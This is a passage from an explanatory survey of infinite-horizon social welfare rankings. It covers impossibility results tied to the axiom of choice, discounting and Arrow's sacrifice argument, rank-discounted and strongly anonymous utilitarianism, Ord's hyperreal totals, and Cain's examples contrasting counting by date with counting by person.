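Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice, the principle that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets even without a rule for selecting them. The proof shows that a complete ranking exists without describing one. Mathematicians sometimes later replace such a proof with an explicit method. Lauwers gives the example of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Its well-known proof shows that a certain point exists without locating it, but others later found algorithms for doing so.

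To see why the same is difficult here, compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, ... and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, .... The first stream is ahead by one unit after every odd date and the second after every even date, so the catching-up criterion cannot rank them. One can rank the second stream higher by using only the totals at even dates. Fixed-step anonymity with strong Pareto gives the same ranking, since the second stream can be rearranged into (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), which is better than the first stream at the first date and equal to it at every other. But in other pairs the lead changes at other dates. To rank all pairs by this method, one has to choose, for every possible set of dates, whether to use the totals at those dates or at the remaining ones, and the choices must be consistent with one another. The axiom of choice guarantees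 that a consistent family of choices exists, but nobody can write one down.

This is only one way to build a complete ranking, so its failure doesn't rule out others. Lauwers (2010) proved in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* that any complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and the Pareto principle yields a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets that belong to the collection and some that don't. Proving that such a collection exists requires the axiom of choice, so no such ranking can be constructed explicitly. The result holds even if there are only two welfare levels and the Pareto principle is weakened to intermediate Pareto.

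Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, independently reached the same conclusion using sets that have no well-defined size. According to Zame, the axioms behind almost all of formal economics neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Greinecker and Nielsen later found a counterexample to the paper's first theorem, but it does not affect this result.

### Leaving pairs unranked or weakening a principle

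Lauwers concludes that a usable ranking can satisfy at most two of completeness, anonymity and Pareto. How to weigh the distant future is an ethical question, and people can't debate or apply a criterion that nobody can state. A usable ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto must therefore leave some pairs unranked.

Lauwers sees this incompleteness as a consequence of taking an unbiased position, and one of his examples supports that view. In one future, the first 3,001 generations have level 0.3 and everyone later has 0.5. In another, the first 2,000 generations have 0.2 and everyone later has 0.5. Compared with a constant level of 0.5, the first future falls short by 600.2 units and the second by 600, so a utilitarian prefers the second. Someone who gives priority to the worst off prefers the first. Both views satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so it seems right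 that those principles alone do not rank the two futures. This defence is less convincing for the alternating streams, where even utilitarians disagree about the ranking.

An incomplete ranking can also be enough in practice. As Asheim and colleagues point out, it may still narrow the available options to a small set of best ones, and a planner never has to compare every conceivable future.

A defender of completeness can instead weaken the Pareto principle. Dubey and colleagues compare versions that differ in how many generations must gain. Under lower asymptotic Pareto, a stream is better if nobody loses and the share of gainers among the first n generations eventually stays above some positive number. Under upper asymptotic Pareto, the share only has to keep returning above such a number, even if it falls close to zero in between. For example, suppose time is divided into blocks that end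 at dates 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. If everyone in every second block gains and nobody loses, the share of gainers swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever, so only the upper version requires that this count as an improvement.

| Pareto principle, combined with finite anonymity | Welfare levels | Is a welfare function possible? | Is a constructible complete ranking possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
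| Strong | Two or more | No | No |
| Intermediate | Two or more | No | No |
| Upper asymptotic | Two or more | No | No |
| Lower asymptotic | Finitely many | Yes | Yes |

The positive result in the last row comes from an explicit formula that Henrik Petri published in 2019. Petri also showed that no welfare function satisfies the lower version when there are infinitely many levels. Dubey and colleagues left open whether a constructible ranking could satisfy it in that case, and a later theorem by Dubey and Laguzzi settles part of that question. Lower asymptotic Pareto implies almost weak Pareto, so if the levels contain a copy of the ordered integers, no constructible complete ranking can satisfy both lower asymptotic Pareto and finite anonymity.

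Petri's formula avoids the conflict for those who can accept a finite scale of welfare and are willing to ignore gains that reach a vanishing share of generations, including any benefit to a single generation, however large. The other way to keep completeness is to weaken finite anonymity, as discounting does by giving each later generation less weight. Discounting is explicit and complete, and it satisfies both strong Pareto and stationarity. Koopmans, who derived discounting from stationarity and four other axioms, admitted an ethical preference for treating generations neutrally, but gave up neutrality because no welfare function could combine it with the other conditions he wanted.

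## What does the conflict mean for how we value the long-term future?

Koopmans responded to the conflict by accepting discounting, which weights each generation's welfare using a discount factor d slightly below 1. The first generation's welfare has weight 1 − d, the second's has (1 − d)d, the third's (1 − d)d², and so on. These weights sum to 1, so a stream with one unit of welfare for every generation has a value of 1.

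Over long periods, a small change in the discount rate has a huge effect. Lauwers gives the smallest return that would justify investing one dollar today to benefit people in a distant year. For year 200, it is about $16 at a rate of 1.4% and $206 at 2.7%. For year 1,000, it is about $1.1 million at 1.4% and $372 billion at 2.7%.

### Exhausting the forest

Lauwers also describes an economy that depends on a forest. If every generation cuts at a rate the forest can sustain, they all live at a level of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and live at 0.1, and then the next n can cut at full capacity and live at 1. The forest then dies out, and every later generation has 0.

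The discounted value of exhausting the forest is (1 − b)(0.1 + b), where b is the discount factor raised to the power n. This is highest when b is 0.45, where it equals 0.3025, compared with 0.25 for preserving the forest. Discounting therefore favours exhausting it. A lower discount rate postpones the destruction but doesn't prevent it, because one can always choose a larger n that keeps b close to 0.45. With a factor of 0.99, the best plan destroys the forest after 158 generations, and with a factor of 0.999 it does so after 1,596.

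### Arrow's case for discounting

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended discounting by considering how much the present generation would have to sacrifice if all generations counted equally. Suppose the first generation can lower its level from 1 to 0 to raise every later generation's level by 0.001. Once there are more than 1,000 later generations, their total gain exceeds the loss, so under undiscounted utilitarianism the first generation should make the sacrifice. The same holds for any finite loss and any permanent gain, however small. Arrow thought it reasonable to require equal treatment of all generations, but found that this contradicted a strong intuition that no generation should have to save an extreme amount.

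With a discount factor of 0.99, the first generation should accept a loss only if it is less than 99 times the permanent gain, so discounting rejects the sacrifice. Koopmans called the impatience that denies distant generations such gains "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

The problem also arises in less extreme examples. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) cites calculations by the economist James Mirrlees showing that, without discounting, plausible economic models require present generations to save up to half of their net income.

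But Arrow's argument supports discounting only if later generations are better off. Lauwers points out that it doesn't settle what happens when growth gives way to decline. Zuber and Asheim cite a model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which capital accumulates and a resource runs down. In that model, discounting makes distant generations worse off than the present one, because it favors earlier generations whether they are rich or poor.

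### The long-run average

Ranking by the long-run average instead would put preserving the forest above exhausting it, since the average is 0.25 if people preserve it and 0 if they exhaust it. It would also rank the stream in which 99 generations in 100 have level 1 above the stream in which only one in 100 does, since their averages are 0.99 and 0.01.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, list "Sacrificing the Patrol" among the works that give ethical significance to averages over time. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers also cite a 1973 paper by the mathematician Paul-André Meyer on medial limits, which extend the idea of a limit to sequences that have none. (Lauwers's 2014 survey cites the 1997 article but doesn't explain the "patrol" in its title.)

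Averages don't always converge, for example when welfare alternates between 0 and 1 in blocks that grow fast enough, so they need an extended limit. This gives even such a stream a value and agrees with the ordinary limit wherever there is one. But Lauwers notes that additive rules are non-constructible if they value all bounded streams and ignore every finite group of generations. A usable rule must therefore leave some streams without an average.

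Ignoring finite groups is also the main ethical problem with the average. A million generations at 0 followed by 1 forever has the same average as 1 forever, so a million wretched generations make no difference. Ranking by the average therefore demands even more of the present than ranking by the plain sum. A permanent gain of fixed size outweighs any suffering by finitely many generations, and if they suffer for no gain at all, the outcome still ranks no worse. Even a gain for every generation may not raise the average, which is 0 for both (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).

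The economist Graciela Chichilnisky called these opposite faults dictatorships of the present and of the future. Discounting is a dictatorship of the present because, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change in welfare levels could reverse the ranking. The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future because no change confined to the early generations could reverse its ranking. Her own rule adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run.

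Suppose we give half the weight to the discounted value, with a factor of 0.99, and half to the long-run average. Exhausting the forest then scores about 0.15 and preserving it 0.25. The first generation should accept a loss up to 199 times as large as a permanent gain to each later generation, so the rule still limits its sacrifice. This compromise is attractive but doesn't restore equality. The weights on individual generations must have a finite sum, so they cannot all be equal, and the rule violates finite anonymity. Lauwers adds that it also violates stationarity.

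### Discounting by rank instead of date

Zuber and Asheim keep strong anonymity and give up part of the Pareto principle. They observe that discounting over time prevents heavy sacrifices by the poor only if generations live in order from worst off to best off. Their rule therefore sorts generations by welfare and discounts by rank, so the worst-off generation has the largest weight no matter when it lives.

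Suppose the stream is (3, 1, 2, 4, 4, ...), with 4 for every generation from the fourth on, and the discount factor is 1/2. Sorting gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 4, ...), so the value is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/8, or 1.875. Discounting the original stream by date gives 2.5, because the first generation is fairly well off. The two methods agree whenever welfare never falls from one generation to the next.

The difference matters for climate policy, which depends heavily on the social discount rate, the return per period that an investment must yield to be worth making. In Zuber and Asheim's model this rate has two parts, one for differences in rank and one for the growth of consumption. Suppose the first part is 1% when ranks follow dates, and each 1% of growth adds 1% to the second. If consumption grows by 2% per generation, the social discount rate is 3%, the same as under ordinary discounting. If consumption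 instead falls by 2% per generation for a time, then jumps permanently above its starting level, the order of ranks reverses during the decline. The first part becomes −1% and the social discount rate is −3%, compared with −1% under ordinary discounting. Zuber and Asheim conclude that a society strongly averse to inequality should cut emissions gradually if it expects later generations to be richer despite climate change, and act forcefully if it expects them to be poorer.

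Some streams cannot be sorted in this way. In (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), infinitely many generations are worse off than the first, so the first has no finite rank. Zuber and Asheim solve this with the limit inferior, the lowest level that welfare keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. Generations below this level count according to their rank, and welfare above it is ignored.

This also determines what the rule requires of the present generation. If the first generation has 100 and everyone later has 1, the first should give up nearly all of its advantage for any permanent gain, because the rule gives no weight to welfare above 1. If the first generation starts level with everyone else, a sacrifice would make it the worst off, so the rule protects it, as ordinary discounting does.

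The rule has a serious problem when good and bad generations alternate forever. The limit inferior is 0 whether one generation in 100 has level 1 or 99 do, so both streams have the value 0, the same as a stream in which every generation has 0. Raising 99% of all generations from 0 to 1 therefore counts as no improvement under the rule. This objection is more direct than Lauwers's argument from shares of generations, because here no generation is made worse off.

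Another option is to keep equal weights but care more about inequality. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper called *Moral demands and the far future* argues that an aversion to inequality strong enough to cancel the demands of the far future would instead require people today to give up most of their resources to help worse-off contemporaries by tiny amounts. Applying rank discounting to individuals would have a similar effect. With a factor of 0.99, someone 1,000 places above another person would have about 1/23,000 of that person's weight.

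### Why accept strong anonymity at such a cost?

In *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) defend strong anonymity by arguing that policies affect who will exist. The Pareto principle compares each person's welfare under one policy with the same person's welfare under another. But climate policies change when people have children and how many they have, so the two futures contain different people. If we number the people in each future by date of birth, the 1,000th person in one is not the 1,000th person in the other, so higher welfare at that place need not be a gain for anyone.

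They then ask how much of the Pareto principle can be kept. They combine strong anonymity with several mild conditions, including continuity and a requirement that some transfers from rich to poor be acceptable if the rich lose little enough. Under these conditions, raising one person's welfare improves the future only if that person starts below the limit inferior. With one further condition on adding people, the same restriction applies when infinitely many people gain. Any criterion that meets all these conditions, not just rank discounting, therefore ignores the 99%.

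In population ethics, the result implies that adding people to an infinite population can never make it better, and that adding a life below the limit inferior makes it worse, even if that life is worth living. Suppose infinitely many people all have welfare 5, so the limit inferior is 5, and a new person arrives with welfare 2. The list becomes (2, 5, 5, 5, ...), the same as if someone had fallen from 5 to 2, so the future is worse. If the newcomer has welfare 9 instead, the list becomes (9, 5, 5, 5, ...), the same as if someone had risen from 5 to 9. That rise doesn't count as an improvement because the person did not start below the limit inferior.

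In their 2022 paper, Asheim and colleagues propose Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism, a rule without rank discounting that sorts streams in the same way but adds up the differences between them with equal weights. It ranks (1, 4.5, 5, 5, ...) above (2, 3, 5, 5, ...) because the first two entries total 5.5 rather than 5, whereas rank discounting with a factor of 1/2 reverses the order. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, report that the new rule selects an efficient and sustainable path in Ramsey's model of economic growth. But equal weights also bring back Arrow's problem, because the rule again justifies a fall from 1 to 0 for one generation if everyone else gains 0.001.

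### Counting with infinite numbers

Ord keeps strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and accepts that an infinite reordering can change a future's value. His method uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. He treats a stream's list of running totals as a single hyperreal number. The totals 1, 2, 3, ... of the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) define an infinite number, ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) is worth 2ω, and (0, 1, 1, ...) is worth ω − 1.

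The table applies four rules to the same streams. Both discounting columns use a discount factor of 0.99, and people exhaust the forest after 79 generations of restraint.

| Stream | Discounting by date | Long-run average | Discounting by rank | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forever | 1 | 1 | 1 | ω |
| 0 for a million generations, then 1 forever | Almost 0 | 1 | Almost 0 | ω − 1,000,000 |
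| 99 generations in 100 at level 1 | 0.994 | 0.99 | 0 | About 0.99ω |
| One generation in 100 at level 1 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0 | About 0.01ω |
| Forest preserved | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | ω/4 |
| Forest exhausted | 0.3025 | 0 | 0 | 86.9 |

Only the hyperreal totals reflect both the loss to the first million generations and the difference between the 1% and the 99%, while giving every generation's welfare the same weight. Their drawback is that they depend on the order of the generations, so the two streams from the basic proof, (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), differ in value by exactly one unit.

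Postponing a stream of value can also lower its worth. Putting a generation at 0 in front of (1, 2, 3, ...) gives (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), which is worth ω less. Ord points out that taking one unit from every generation produces the same stream, and any Pareto principle must count that as a loss. The lower value therefore need not come from a bias against delay, even though it looks like one.

Using hyperreals does not remove the limits on complete rankings. Giving every stream a definite value still requires choosing consistently between sets of dates, such as the even and the odd ones, and this requires the axiom of choice. Ord therefore accepts a comparison only if it holds under every such set of choices, which gives the same incomplete ranking as the overtaking criterion.

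He adds a measure of how much better one future is than another, which is useful under uncertainty. For example, a 60% chance of two units per generation forever, with a 40% chance of nothing, is worth 1.2ω, while a guaranteed one unit per generation forever is worth only ω.

Arrow's objection applies in full, since a permanent gain of 0.001 is worth about 0.001ω, more than any finite sacrifice. Ord tentatively answers by limiting what morality demands instead of changing the values. On this view, it would be better, and praiseworthy, for the present generation to accept a large loss for a small gain to every later one, but it may be permissible to refuse. This separates how good a future is from how much people must give up for it, two questions that discounting combines. But a government that has to set a savings rate still has no guidance on where the limit lies.

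### Dates or people?

Ord also considers the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a finite supply of energy could sustain infinitely many years of conscious experience if activity alternated with ever longer periods of hibernation. On Ord's measure, the value of such a future may be only about the logarithm of ω, a vanishingly small fraction of the value of constant flourishing, although people usually assume that the two futures would be equally good. Those who hibernate might have the same experiences as they would otherwise, only later, so whether they lose anything depends on whether we add up welfare by date or by life.

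The two methods disagree about the headache example, and Cain also describes a more extreme case. Infinitely many immortal people are spread through space, with finitely many in any finite region, and a sphere starts one foot wide and grows by a foot every year. Under the first action, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. The second action reverses this.

| | First action | Second action |
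|---|---|---|
| At any date | Finitely many suffer, infinitely many are happy | Finitely many are happy, infinitely many suffer |
| In any life that starts outside the sphere | A finite time of happiness, then suffering forever | A finite time of suffering, then happiness forever |

The first action is better if the Pareto principle applies to dates, because every date goes better under it, but the second is better if the principle applies to people, because every person has a better life under it. Cain thinks we should clearly choose the second. As with the headaches, the conflict doesn't arise in the simple model with one generation at each date.

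Counting by date also faces a difficulty from physics, because observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which events are simultaneous. In another of Cain's examples, an action produces an endless series of good events worth 1 each and an endless series of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest −1. For one observer, each good event coincides with the bad event at the same place in its series, so the running total stays at +1/2. For another, the first bad event comes before everything else and each good event coincides with the next bad one, so the running total stays at −1/2. Under a rule based on running totals, the action is therefore better than doing nothing for the first observer and worse for the second. Ord acknowledges a related problem for infinite space, where his method needs a central point from which to start adding but physics provides no such point.

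Counting by person avoids the disagreement between observers in Cain's example if, when we add up the good and bad in each life, everyone is better off under the same action. But this works only if the same people exist whatever we do, and choices that shape the distant future usually change who will live in it.
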